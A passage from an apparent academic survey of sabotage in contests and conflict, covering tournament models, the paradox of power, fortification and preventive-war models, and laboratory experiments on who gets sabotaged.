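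Where levelling revives effort, it can revive sabotage too. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Sabotage*, conclude that contests that respond strongly to effort also encourage sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite evidence that handicaps, which make horse races more even, lead to more interference between riders. Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, compared four levels of competitive intensity and found that fiercer competition generally increased both effort and the tendency to sabotage. This is only indirect evidence about levelling, because they did not vary the size of anyone's lead.

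### Why the ablest may stay out

A player who expects heavy sabotage can also decline to compete. In Münster's equal-chances equilibrium, ability no longer improves a player's chance of winning, but more able players still work harder. With costs of 1 and 1.25, the leader spends 0.625K² on work and sabotage, while each rival spends 0.5K². All of them have the same chance of winning the same prize, so the leader has the lowest expected payoff.

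With Gumbel luck and a prize of 8, the expected net gains are as follows.

| | Leader | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Without sabotage | 2.35 | 1.04 |
| With sabotage | 0.69 | 1.09 |

The leader loses most of its gain, but the rivals keep very little of that loss. If each player could earn 0.75 elsewhere, the leader would do better to leave and the two rivals would do better to stay. The contest would then certainly select one of the less able candidates.

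In this example, a lower cost of effort makes a player worse off because the others aim their sabotage at the leader. If the leader worked only as hard as a rival, it would fall behind, so it works more, and the extra work outweighs the saving on each unit of effort. Münster's Proposition 4 shows that this result depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. If output is proportional to effort, greater ability lowers a player's expected gain when cost is a power of effort, such as its square. The two effects cancel when cost rises exponentially, and greater ability raises the expected gain when cost rises faster still.

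An organiser can keep the ablest in the contest with a fixed payment for taking part, but would then be paying the less able more than they need to stay. Münster also notes that people have less reason to acquire skills they expect to attract sabotage. This could happen even if everyone still entered the contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider the absence of the best contestants particularly harmful in patent races and innovation tournaments, where much of the public benefit may come from the strongest entrants.

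There is little direct evidence that capable people stay out of contests to avoid sabotage. Amegashie's survey offers only anecdotal evidence, from countries where insults and character assassination leave politics to people with poorer alternatives. Such people might dominate politics there for other reasons, such as low pay or corruption.

In the model, a very able player also has less reason to leave than a moderately able one. If the rivals' costs are twice the leader's instead of 1.25 times, sabotage can no longer level the contest. The leader then expects a net gain of 1.65, compared with 1.14 for each rival, and would stay even if every player could earn 1 elsewhere.

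## Sabotage over several rounds and against future rivals

In the models so far, everyone chooses work and sabotage once, at the same time. Promotion contests, campaigns and research races last longer, and contestants often see who is ahead before deciding whom to attack, so a player who works hard early may only make itself the next target.

In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, Gürtler and Münster (2009) studied this problem with a contest simple enough to solve by hand. Three players compete over two rounds for a single prize. In each round, a player can work to move one step forward and can also sabotage one rival to move it one step back. Work is free, and each act of sabotage costs less than an eighteenth of the prize. The players see one another's positions between the rounds. Whoever is furthest ahead at the end wins, and a random draw settles ties.

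### Catchable and uncatchable leads

We have to solve the last round first, because choices in the first round depend on what players expect to happen later. Everyone works in the last round, since work is free and nobody can attack afterwards. Whether they also sabotage depends on their positions. Suppose the prize is 100, an act of sabotage costs 5, and the leader faces two rivals who are level with each other.

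| Leader's lead | Attacks in the last round | Leader's expected gain | Each rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three, one against each player | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| One step | Two, both against the leader | 0 | 45 |
| Two steps | Three, two of them against the leader | 45 | 20 |
| Three steps or more | None | 100 | 0 |

A one-step lead is worse than no lead at all, because both rivals attack and the leader drops to one step behind and always loses. With a two-step lead, two attacks bring the leader back to its rivals' starting level, but the leader also sets one rival back and wins half the time. A leader three steps ahead would still win after two attacks, so its rivals don't attack.

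The leader is therefore the main target as long as its rivals' sabotage could still change the result. Once the lead is uncatchable, the attacks stop altogether.

Whether rivals attack a leader who is two steps ahead also depends on how far apart the rivals are. Overturning a two-step lead takes both of them, and if one holds off, the other attacks in vain. So besides the equilibrium in which both attack, there is one in which neither does. Gürtler and Münster set the second aside because both rivals would gain by agreeing to attack. But if the third player is even one step behind the second, it can't win whatever happens to the leader, so it has no reason to help. The second player can't catch the leader alone, so the leader takes the prize unopposed.

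A one-step lead is worth nothing against two close rivals, but it also gives the leader an expected gain of 95 when the third player is far behind. The contest is then effectively between two players. The leader attacks the runner-up 90 percent of the time to protect itself, while the runner-up attacks only 10 percent of the time.

All of this assumes that one attack sets the victim back one step. If one attack could set the leader back four steps, a rival three steps behind could catch up too.

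### Why nobody wants to be first

Suppose all three players start level. If none of them works or sabotages in the first round, they enter the last round level and each expects to gain 28.3. A player who acts while the other two do nothing has three options.

- It can work. This puts it one step ahead of two level rivals, who both attack it, and it expects to gain nothing.
- It can sabotage a rival. It then shares the lead with the third player, one step ahead of its victim. In the last round the two leaders attack each other and the victim attacks one of them at random, so the saboteur wins a quarter of the time. After paying for two attacks, it expects 15.
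- It can do both. The attacks in the last round then bring all three players level, and it expects 23.3, again after paying for two attacks.

All three options are worse than doing nothing, so nobody works in the first round, even though work is free. If sabotage were impossible or too expensive, all three players would work in both rounds. Under the threat of sabotage, the organiser therefore loses both the output that saboteurs destroy and the output that players never produce.

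In another possible equilibrium, all three players work in the first round because each expects the attacks in the last round to fall less heavily on whoever is ahead. Gürtler and Münster find this less plausible because the attackers need to coordinate on a target, and the player in front is the obvious choice.

They also show that the result doesn't require work to be free or movement to be in whole steps. Their general version extends Münster's model, in which sabotage can give all players the same chance of winning, to any number of rounds and to three or more players who may differ in ability. If the last round always ends with equal chances, an early lead neither helps a player win nor changes how much that player works and sabotages in the last round. Early effort would only leave a player worse off, so nobody works or sabotages until the last round.

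The conclusion holds only if no player can build an uncatchable lead early. If a round of work moved a player forward by three steps, anyone who worked while the others did nothing would win outright. By the table's figures, even two steps would be enough to get players to work, because a two-step lead is worth 45 and a level position only 28.3. Gürtler and Münster leave open what happens when a player can build such a lead but only with considerable effort, which is probably more common in practice.

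The result also depends on there being more than two players and a single prize. With only two players, both work and sabotage in both rounds, because neither can avoid attack by letting someone else take the lead. The single prize distinguishes this contest from those favoured by Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, in which the worst performers lose their jobs.

Few real contestants do nothing until the final weeks, because work usually earns something itself, such as wages or sales, and rivals can rarely undo it as easily as in the model. The model is more useful for comparing contests. It predicts that people will hold back more when they can see the standings, when sabotage is easy, and when several rivals are close enough to gain from attacking whoever moves ahead.

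### Hiding progress, helping rivals and self-sabotage

If players could not see the standings after the first round, they could not single out the leader, and Gürtler and Münster note that players would then have good reason to work from the start. A player who is ahead would like to hide its progress. An organiser might hide everyone's progress, and economists have tried this remedy in laboratory experiments.

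A player who can't hide a lead may try to get rid of it. Gürtler and Münster (2013), in *Rational self-sabotage*, added the option of helping a rival and assumed that sabotage imposes a psychic cost on its victims on top of the lost output. In their model, the leader suffers the most sabotage in the final stage, so players help their rivals early on and even sabotage themselves.

This can make sense because sabotage evens out the players' chances of winning. With three players in an interior equilibrium, the total amount of sabotage in the last round is fixed, and it is distributed so that everyone ends up level. A player who throws away one unit of its own early output suffers two-thirds of a unit less sabotage, and each rival suffers a third of a unit more. A player who gives one rival an extra unit of output suffers a third of a unit less, because that rival becomes a bigger target. In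 both cases the player's chance of winning stays at one in three. These moves are worthwhile only if attacks hurt the player as well as destroying output, and if the moves take little enough effort. For example, an engineer who dreads becoming the office target might let a colleague take the credit for a joint project without giving up any real chance of promotion.

With only two players, hiding one's ability matters if each is unsure how good the other is. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2012) studies two workers who compete over two periods and can see each other's productivity but not ability. In each period a worker can work, sabotage or do nothing. Sabotage cancels the rival's work and takes somewhat more effort than working.

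Suppose an able worker produces 6 by working and 3 by doing nothing, while a less able worker produces 3 by working and 1 by doing nothing. Sabotage cancels the output that a rival's effort adds. An idle less able worker is 2 behind a less able rival who works, and could close that gap by either working or sabotage, but chooses to work because working is easier. Against an able rival who works, the gap is 5. Working narrows it to 3 and sabotage narrows it to 2, because the rival's effort adds 3 while the less able worker's own effort adds only 2. The less able worker may then prefer sabotage, but only if they believe the rival is probably able.

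First-period output can reveal who is able. If both workers work hard, anyone who produces 6 must be able and risks being sabotaged in the second period. An able worker who makes no effort produces 3, the same as a less able colleague who works hard. Ishida compares this to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because a good performance would bring tougher targets. He shows that, when sabotage is neither too easy nor too difficult, no pay scheme of the kind he considers can get both kinds of worker to work hard in both periods.

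An employer can still prevent the sabotage itself in one of two ways. A fast-track scheme puts more of the reward in the first period. Able workers then reveal their ability, but too little remains at stake in the second period to make sabotaging them worthwhile. However, less able workers who discover that they face an able rival stop trying in the second period. A late-selection scheme puts more of the reward in the second period. Able workers avoid drawing attention by doing nothing in the first period, while less able workers work in both. This scheme fails where able workers are common, because less able workers would assume that they faced one and sabotage them anyway.

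Ishida expects fast tracks to suit industries such as software, where a few talented people account for much of the value, and late selection to suit car manufacturing, where every stage has to go well. Under either scheme, the threat of sabotage wastes effort even though nobody commits sabotage. A researcher who finds little sabotage in an organisation therefore can't conclude that the threat has little influence there.

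### When the leaders do the attacking

In these models, leaders face sabotage from trailing players late in the contest. Earlier, stronger players may have more reason to attack weaker ones, because they can influence whom they face later.

In one example, Gürtler and Münster gave two of their three players a one-step head start. If all three worked rather than sabotaged in the first round, the underdog would enter the last round one step behind but in the best position. The leaders would attack each other, and the underdog would attack one of them and win half the time. With a prize of 100 and a sabotage cost of 5, the underdog would expect a gain of 45 and each leader 20.

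The leaders can prevent this by pushing the underdog out of reach in the first round. Once the underdog is two steps behind, it gives up, and each leader expects to gain 45 from the remaining contest between the two of them. A leader that attacked the other leader instead might end up alone in front, with two rivals about to attack it. In Gürtler and Münster's equilibrium, everyone works in the first round, and each leader also attacks the underdog about 90 percent of the time. The underdog attacks each leader about 8 percent of the time. The underdog's expected gain falls to 0.4, while each leader's rises to 40.

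In a preventive attack between states, the attacker fears that its target will grow stronger. The underdog is a threat even if it doesn't grow stronger, because it can win by surviving until the leaders fight each other. This result is less secure than the one about holding back, because Gürtler and Münster could derive it only in their simple version of the contest.

In the model of Amegashie and Runkel's *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005), the strongest player has a reason to sabotage someone they may never meet. Four players compete in two semi-finals and a final. Each match is an all-pay auction, won by the player who exerts more effort. Before the semi-finals, players can help the weaker player in the other semi-final, for instance by subsidising their costs. Amegashie and Runkel call this indirect sabotage because its purpose is to eliminate the stronger player.

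Suppose A values the prize at 40, B at 30, C at 20 and D at 10. In an all-pay final, the player with the lower valuation expects to gain nothing, and the other expects to gain the difference between the two valuations. A therefore expects 10 from a final against B, but 30 from a final against D.

When A plays C in one semi-final and B plays D in the other, A is the only player who sabotages. Without sabotage, B would almost certainly reach the final, because D would expect to gain nothing there and would barely compete. A puts 2.5 into helping D, which is enough because B also has little reason to compete, since it would probably meet A in the final and gain nothing.

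| | Without sabotage | With sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| D's chance of beating B | Close to 0% | 71% |
| A's chance of reaching the final | Close to 100% | 85% |
| A's chance of winning the prize | 63% | 68% |
| B's chance of winning the prize | 38% | 12% |
| A's expected net gain | 10 | 14.6 |

A is less likely to reach the final because C, who could beat D, now has a reason to try. A still benefits overall because A's opponent in the final is usually much weaker. Total effort across the three matches falls by about a third because the two strongest players meet in the final less often.

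The result requires A's advantage over B to be at least as large as B's advantage over C. A then always has more to gain from its semi-final than C does. C expects to gain nothing from the match, so it has no reason to engage in sabotage. B would like C to eliminate A, but C would need more help than it is worthwhile for B to give. D would gain nothing against any finalist.

When the gaps between neighbouring players are all equal, as they are here, A spends a quarter of one gap on sabotage. Doubling the gaps would double that amount, so a more unequal contest has more sabotage, all of it by the leader. But the model allows no direct attacks, so B, C and D can't gang up on A. It shows that a leader can have a motive for sabotage, but it doesn't show whether the leader would be safe from everyone else.

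If A plays B in one semi-final and C plays D in the other, nobody sabotages. A and B would both still rather meet D than C in the final, and by the same amount, so anything A did to help D would make B fight harder for its place in the final and cancel A's gain. C and D expect to gain nothing from a final against either A or B, so they don't care which one they would meet. In the remaining arrangement, where A plays D and B plays C, Amegashie and Runkel rule out any equilibrium without randomisation in which nobody sabotages or only A does. B has more to gain there, because it would much rather meet D than A.

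Party primaries resemble semi-finals in this respect. Amegashie and Runkel mention supporters of George W. Bush who discussed sabotaging the 2004 Democratic primary so that the weakest candidate would win. Howard Dean, an early favourite, lost the nomination after a series of negative reports in pro-Bush media, although Amegashie and Runkel acknowledge that he may simply have had too little support among Democrats.

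Sabotage can also be a handicap in an elimination contest. *When sabotage fails* (Klunover, 2021) finds that, under certain conditions, players who refuse to sabotage are more likely to win the whole tournament. Opponents produce extra output to offset the attacks they expect, so a saboteur would do better if it could commit to not attacking. But that promise isn't credible, because an opponent who believed it would stop producing the extra output, and the saboteur would then gain by attacking.

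The victims respond differently in the two models. Klunover's victims make up the loss because they have as good a chance of winning the final as their attackers. B could also fight harder after A helps D, but it has less reason to because it expects to gain little from reaching the final.

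## Dividing resources among production, defence and attack

Most of the contests discussed so far have an organiser, such as an employer, who sets the prizes and can punish sabotage. War has no such organiser, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out. States have to protect themselves, and they can't use the resources they spend on protection or attack to get ahead. An attacker may also be able to take what its rival has made instead of only damaging it. A rich leader is therefore a more attractive target, but it can also afford better defences.

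### The paradox of power

One might expect strong combatants to grow steadily stronger at the expense of weak ones. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the opposite often happens, because the poorer side has good reason to put more of its resources into fighting. In his model, two sides each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting determines how they split it. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a set of notes named after Hirshleifer's article, gives the equations. If Fᵢ is what side i spends on fighting, side 1's share of the pool is

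p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

Here m has the same role as the power r in the family of lottery contests, so a higher m makes fighting more decisive.

Suppose the pool, I, is simply the sum of what the two sides produce.

1. One more unit of fighting raises side 1's share by m · p₁ · p₂ / F₁, so it brings in that amount times I.
2. The same unit of resources would have added one unit to the pool, of which side 1 would have received p₁.
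3. Side 1 therefore adds fighting until F₁ = m · p₂ · I, and side 2 until F₂ = m · p₁ · I.
4. If side 1 fought more than side 2, it would have the larger share. Step 3 would then require side 2 to fight more, which is a contradiction. The two sides must fight equally and split the pool evenly.

If the richer side has 150 units of resources, the poorer side has 50 and m is 1, each spends 50 on fighting, which is all of the poorer side's resources but a third of the richer side's. The richer side produces 100 and loses half of it.

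An even split is possible only if the poorer side can match the richer side's fighting, which requires the richer side to have no more than 1 + 2/m times the poorer side's resources. That limit is three times when m is 1 and one and a half times when m is 4. When the two sides have resources of 150 and 50, more decisive fighting has the following effect.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's fighting | Poorer side's fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
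|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 64 | 50 | 53 | 32 |
| 4 | 69 | 50 | 63 | 17 |

The richer side starts with three times the poorer side's resources. When m is 4, it ends with 3.7 times the poorer side's income, so the paradox fails. In this example, the paradox fails once m exceeds about 3.4. Hirshleifer similarly concludes that, in general, the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

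Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, found support for the paradox of power in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 participants. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, modelled groups that fight one another while their members fight among themselves. They found that the paradox holds within groups but not between them, so it may be a poor guide to rivalry between states.

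Hirshleifer's model is also unfavourable to the leader because none of its output is safe and its skill at production does not help it win. In the simple two-player tournament, by contrast, the leader's output counted towards victory, so sabotage could not level the contest when the players had similar skill at sabotage.

### Weapons and fortifications

In Hirshleifer's model, fighting serves as both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, separated the two by distinguishing offensive weapons from fortifications. They asked whether there could be a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody makes weapons and all property is secure.

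A simplified version with one leader and one laggard shows what this takes.

1. The leader divides its resources R between fortifications H and production, so its output is R − H.
2. The laggard sees the fortifications and decides how many weapons W to make. It uses the rest of its resources for production.
3. The laggard captures a share θW / (H + θW) of the leader's output, where θ is how effective a unit of weapons is against a unit of fortifications.

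The first unit of weapons is the most useful one. It captures roughly θ/H of the leader's output and costs the laggard one unit of its own. If even that unit isn't worth making, the laggard makes no weapons at all. Defence therefore deters every attack if θ(R − H) is no greater than H, which means that

H ≥ θR / (1 + θ)

Suppose the leader again has 150 units and the laggard 50, and that θ is 0.5.

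| Leader's fortifications | Laggard's weapons | Leader ends with | Laggard ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 53 | 104 |
| 25 | 29 | 79 | 67 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With fortifications of 25, the leader produces 125 but loses 46 of it to attack. Doubling the fortifications reduces output by another 25 units but prevents these losses entirely, so the leader does best to deter the laggard completely.

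If θ is greater than 1, complete deterrence would take more than half of the leader's resources. The leader does better to spend half on fortifications and accept some losses. When θ is 4, for instance, the leader spends 75 on fortifications and keeps only 37.5 of the 75 it produces. The laggard spends 19 on weapons and ends up with 69, more than the leader.

The laggard in this model spends most on weapons when θ is 4. As weapons become more effective beyond that point, it spends less because a few are enough. Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a greater advantage for attackers can, under certain conditions, lead to better outcomes overall. In this model, however, the leader loses more as θ rises.

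Attack is less attractive if it destroys much of what the attacker hoped to take. If the attack destroyed half of the captured output, the leader could deter the laggard with fortifications of 30 instead of 50. A saboteur in a tournament gains from the destruction itself, so defences strong enough to deter a thief may not deter a saboteur.

### A richer leader

*The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015) describes a dilemma that faced the first civilisations. Prosperity attracted predation, so an economy that could produce a surplus also needed a state that could protect it.

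In the simplified model, the two effects of wealth cancel out. A leader with twice the resources has twice as much to lose and needs twice the fortifications, but it also has twice as much to build them with. Complete deterrence always takes the same fraction of its resources, θ/(1 + θ), which is a third when θ is 0.5.

That fraction is a bigger problem for a leader that is only slightly ahead. After fortifying, the leader has R/(1 + θ) left for production. If it started with less than 1 + θ times the laggard's resources, it now produces less than the laggard. When θ is 0.5 and the laggard has 50 units, a leader with 75 must put 25 into fortifications and produces no more than the laggard, while a leader with 150 still produces twice as much as the laggard.

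So far the laggard has needed no defences. If the leader might attack too, the laggard would have to devote a third of its resources to defence, which would make production less rewarding. A laggard with less than a third of the leader's resources would then do better to give up production and put everything into weapons. The leader could prevent this only by fortifying more heavily. A leader that poses no threat to its rivals may therefore need less defence.

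A leader that is very far ahead may decide not to deter attacks. In *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995), one family line can prey on another, and each generation of the potential victims chooses how much to spend on fortifications. If the predators are poor enough compared with their victims, the victims prefer to tolerate the predation.

To see why, suppose that in the simplified model the laggard has only 10 units of resources, while the leader still has 150. Complete deterrence still takes 50 units, because the leader has to make even the first weapon unprofitable. If the leader puts only 23 into fortifications, the laggard puts all 10 of its units into weapons and takes 18 percent of the leader's output. The leader keeps 104, slightly more than the 100 it would keep with complete deterrence. With these figures, toleration is the better choice once the leader has more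 than 12 times the laggard's resources.

Victims may not tolerate predation indefinitely. Grossman and Kim find that predators' wealth grows relative to their victims' over the generations, until the victims do better to spend resources on deterrence. Generations that do so accumulate productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated predation.

In Gürtler and Münster's tournament, rivals stopped attacking a leader they could no longer catch. Here the laggard keeps attacking from far behind because it wants the leader's output, not its position. A very large lead may therefore stop rivals from trying to overtake the leader but not from trying to steal from it.

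### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Waiting can also hurt attackers if they expect a rival to become much stronger. A preventive attack is meant to stop the rival from gaining that strength. Such an attack is puzzling at first, because war destroys things that both sides value. Both would do better to agree to the shares of the spoils they expect from a war and avoid the destruction.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives several reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. One is a commitment problem. A rising state would like to prevent an attack by promising its declining rival generous terms for years to come. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. If the rising state can't concede enough at once, the declining state does better to attack while it is still strong.

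A two-period version makes the condition exact. The two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period and value both periods equally. The declining side would win a war with probability p in the first period and q in the second. The winner takes the benefit from then on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by c in whichever period it happens.

1. Attacking now gives the declining side an expected 2p − c.
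2. If it waits, it can receive at most 1 in the first period, which is the whole benefit.
3. In the second period, the rising side needs to offer only what the declining side could expect from a war at that point, which is q − c.
4. The declining side therefore attacks if 2p − c is greater than 1 + q − c. The costs cancel, leaving 2p − q > 1.

Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.3 and c is 0.1. Then 2p − q is 1.3, and the declining side attacks because it expects 1.5 from war and at most 1.2 from waiting. The rising side expects only 0.3 from war, so both would prefer a peaceful settlement that gave the declining side 1.6 and the rising side 0.4. But at least 0.6 of the declining side's share would have to come in the second period, when the rising side would give up only 0.2.

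If p is 0.6 instead, 2p − q is 0.9 and peace is possible. The declining side expects 1.1 from war, so the rising side can satisfy it by giving up 0.9 of the first period's benefit. Giving up that much is still better for the rising side than fighting.

The declining side's chances drop by 50 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second, but the size of the drop isn't all that matters. We can rewrite the condition as p − q > 1 − p, so the drop must be greater than the declining side's present chance of losing. Only the current favourite can meet this condition.

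A longer future makes attack more likely and can give even a weaker side a reason to attack. If the winner of a war benefits for n later periods instead of one, the condition for attacking becomes n(p − q) > 1 − p. With two later periods, the side with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3 would attack after all.

The result also depends on how the two sides divide their combined savings from avoiding war in the second period. In step 3, the rising side keeps all of these savings. If the declining side kept them instead, it would receive q + c and would attack only if 2p − q were greater than 1 + 2c.

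*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) restates Fearon's model with an indefinite future. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and if the states are patient enough, the declining one attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys 10 percent of the benefits, and 25 points if it destroys 20 percent. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first can cause war in the same way, because a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival. If war destroys 20 percent of the benefits, peace breaks down when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked.

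In these models, "rising" and "declining" refer to what the sides could achieve in a war, not to who is ahead in wealth or technology. A technological frontrunner is a rising power if its lead has not yet become military strength. Its rivals can still fight on good terms today but expect to lose that ability, so p is high and q is low. Once the lead has given the frontrunner a decisive military advantage, p is low as well, and its rivals have much less reason to attack. A lead may therefore be most dangerous to the frontrunner when rivals can foresee the military advantage it will bring and can still act to prevent it.

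Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in power and can apply even to the leader. A state may be able to deter its rival for ever but find the expense too great. If both states are very patient, at least one prefers war when the military spending needed to preserve peace takes a larger share of their combined resources than a war would destroy. In 1953 President Eisenhower expected that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of doing so indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship.

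Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing accounts of the commitment problem don't explain how fighting solves it. In the two-period version, war solves the problem because the winner takes everything. After an attack that only delays a rival, such as a strike on a nuclear facility, the attacker may have to decide whether to attack again a few years later.

Declining states may also have better options than all-out war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. If it contains the rival in limited ways, a hostile rival has less reason to pretend to be friendly. The rival's cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, which can be enough to prevent war even when a large shift in power is coming. This approach fails if the declining state knows that the rival's aims are incompatible with its own.

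### When the rival's investment is hidden

The models of preventive attack above take the shift in power as given, as if it came from economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it pays off. The threat deters the investment, so there is neither a shift in power nor a war.

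This protection is lost when a state can invest in secret, because it may hope to shift the balance of power before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it has invested.

A small game with made-up figures shows how such attacks can hit states that have invested nothing. Suppose a state can spend 20 on a secret weapons programme. If its rival doesn't attack, the state gains 50 from the programme and the rival loses 100. The rival can spend 20 on an attack that would destroy the programme, but it can't tell whether the programme exists.

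1. If the state never invested, the rival would never attack, and the state would then want to invest.
2. If the state always invested, the rival would always attack, and investing would be a waste.
3. In equilibrium, the state invests 20 percent of the time. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then 20, the same as the cost of attacking.
4. The rival attacks 60 percent of the time. A programme then has a 40 percent chance of surviving to bring in 50, which just covers its cost of 20.

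Because the rival attacks without knowing whether the state has a programme, 80 percent of its attacks hit a state without one. If the rival could see the investment, the state would never invest and the rival would never attack.

When attacks cost less, a larger share of them are mistakes. If an attack cost 10 instead of 20, the state would invest only 10 percent of the time. The rival would attack as often as before, but 90 percent of its attacks would be mistakes. How often the rival attacks depends on how much the state stands to gain from a programme. If that gain rose from 50 to 100, the rival would attack 80 percent of the time.

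The state would like to prove that it has no programme, but its promise is hard to believe if it could secretly start one the next day. In later work on territorial disputes, Grossman finds a similar weakness in peace that rests on fortifications. Two states can settle a dispute by dividing the territory and fortifying the border, but the settlement may break down because of military innovations that neither state can verify.

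Secrecy can protect the leader of a tournament because its rivals can't tell whom to attack. Secrecy offers less protection when rivals already know which state to fear and are unsure only about how much progress it has made.

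## Laboratory experiments on who gets sabotaged

In a real workplace, a victim may never learn that a colleague withheld information, and an outsider rarely knows which candidate was strongest to begin with. In the laboratory, experimenters avoid both problems because they decide who is strong and record every act of sabotage.

### Leaders in the final round

In theory, players who work hard early in a contest with several rounds become the next targets of sabotage. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) tested this with groups of three. Players who led at the start of the final round were sabotaged more than the others, and the prospect of that sabotage reduced effort in the earlier rounds.

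They also tested hiding the interim standings as a remedy, and productive effort rose. Players who can't see the standings have no reason to single out the leader, but they can still gain by damaging a rival picked at random.

Hiding the standings can also reduce effort. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid people a fixed wage for a task and found that they worked harder when they learned how they ranked. When participants could also pay to damage one another's work, effort was significantly lower than with rankings alone. Hiding the standings may therefore reduce effort somewhat where sabotage is difficult and increase it somewhat where sabotage is easy.

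### Favourites and underdogs

In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004) put 180 students in groups of three for 30 rounds to study contests in which some players are stronger from the outset. In each round, the students first decided whether to sabotage each of their two rivals. Sabotage raised the victim's cost of effort. They then chose their effort in a lottery contest, where the same effort cost an underdog 40 percent more than a favourite. The winner received 1,500 Talers, the laboratory's currency, and each loser 500, while an act of sabotage cost only 5.

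At that price, players who cared only about money would have sabotaged both rivals in every round. When saboteurs were anonymous, the students carried out 48 to 63 percent of the possible attacks, depending on the mix of players. The table shows how often they attacked in the unequal groups.

| Group | Saboteur and target | Saboteur anonymous | Saboteur identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog attacks favourite | 74% | 56% |
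| | Underdog attacks other underdog | 67% | 42% |
| | Favourite attacks each underdog | 50% | 61% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite attacks other favourite | 61% | 42% |
| | Favourite attacks underdog | 55% | 36% |
| | Underdog attacks each favourite | 50% | 43% |

When attackers' identities were hidden, rivals made 74 percent of their possible attacks on a lone favourite, compared with 58 percent on each underdog. Much of that gap arose because the favourite attacked less often than the underdogs did. Underdogs attacked the favourite only slightly more often than they attacked each other, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This difference was larger and statistically significant when players could see who had attacked them. Favourites also attacked each other somewhat more often than they attacked an underdog, but the evidence for this is weak.

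Even a slight preference for attacking favourites is surprising, because attacking an underdog paid better. Sabotage raised the victim's costs in proportion, so it added more to an underdog's already high costs. If nobody else attacks and all three players then choose their equilibrium effort, an underdog gains about 29 Talers by sabotaging the other underdog but only 21 by sabotaging the favourite, before paying for the attack. The students may have assumed that they should stop the strongest player, or thought it fair to hold that player back. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about how people choose targets, but it doesn't test Münster's lemma, in which an attack does the same damage to any rival.

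With one favourite and two underdogs, the favourite won 43 percent of the rounds, slightly less than the 47 percent it would have won if everyone had suffered the same amount of sabotage and chosen the equilibrium effort. Sabotage can't account for the whole gap, because the underdogs also worked much harder than the theory predicted.

A lone underdog facing two favourites attacked each of them half the time, compared with 74 percent for underdogs facing a single favourite. Harbring and colleagues interpret this as resignation, which would mean that the discouragement effect applies to sabotage as well as to work. But a lone underdog also has no one to help it bring a favourite down. The experiment varied the number of favourites but not the size of their lead, so it can't show whether a bigger lead would have discouraged attacks.

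Being attacked may also discourage players more than starting at a disadvantage. In groups with two favourites, favourites who had been attacked once put in less effort than an underdog who had not been attacked, even though effort still cost the favourites less. The attack can't fully explain this, because players in equal groups who had also been attacked once and had the same effort costs as these favourites worked harder.

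### Retaliation and the fear of attack

Half of the students in this experiment could see who had sabotaged them. They were more likely to sabotage a player who had attacked them in the previous round. Identifying the saboteurs still reduced sabotage overall in the unequal groups. A lone favourite suffered 56 percent of the possible attacks instead of 74 percent, and a lone underdog 36 percent instead of 55 percent. It did not reduce sabotage in groups of equals.

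Anonymity also spread retaliation to players who had done nothing. In groups with two favourites, a favourite who had been attacked once by an unknown player sabotaged both rivals in the next round 46 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when the favourite knew who was responsible.

*An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) compared participants who kept the same opponent over a series of two-person tournaments with others who changed opponents. Those with a constant opponent chose sabotage less often, but used more of it when they did. Less able participants also performed poorly against a constant opponent, which looks like the discouragement effect. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the better players in this experiment suffered more sabotage, a result that doesn't always follow from the two-player models.

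People may also sabotage a rival because they expect the rival to sabotage them. *Gender Differences in Sabotage* (Dato and Nieken, 2018) studied 384 people who competed in pairs. Each player spent five minutes turning words into numbers, earning a point for each correct letter, and could then pay to remove up to 70 of their opponent's points. The winner received 300 talers and the loser 120.

A simple example shows why expectations matter here. Suppose a player has 100 points and knows that the opponent has 90.

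- If the player expects no sabotage, it can win without attacking.
- If it expects to lose 20 points, it has to remove 15 of the opponent's points to stay ahead, which costs 9 talers.
- If it expects to lose 40 points, it has to remove 35, which costs 50 talers.

All of these costs are well below the 180 talers at stake, so fear of being attacked can lead a leader to sabotage. That fear is reasonable, because an opponent who is 10 points behind can't win without attacking.

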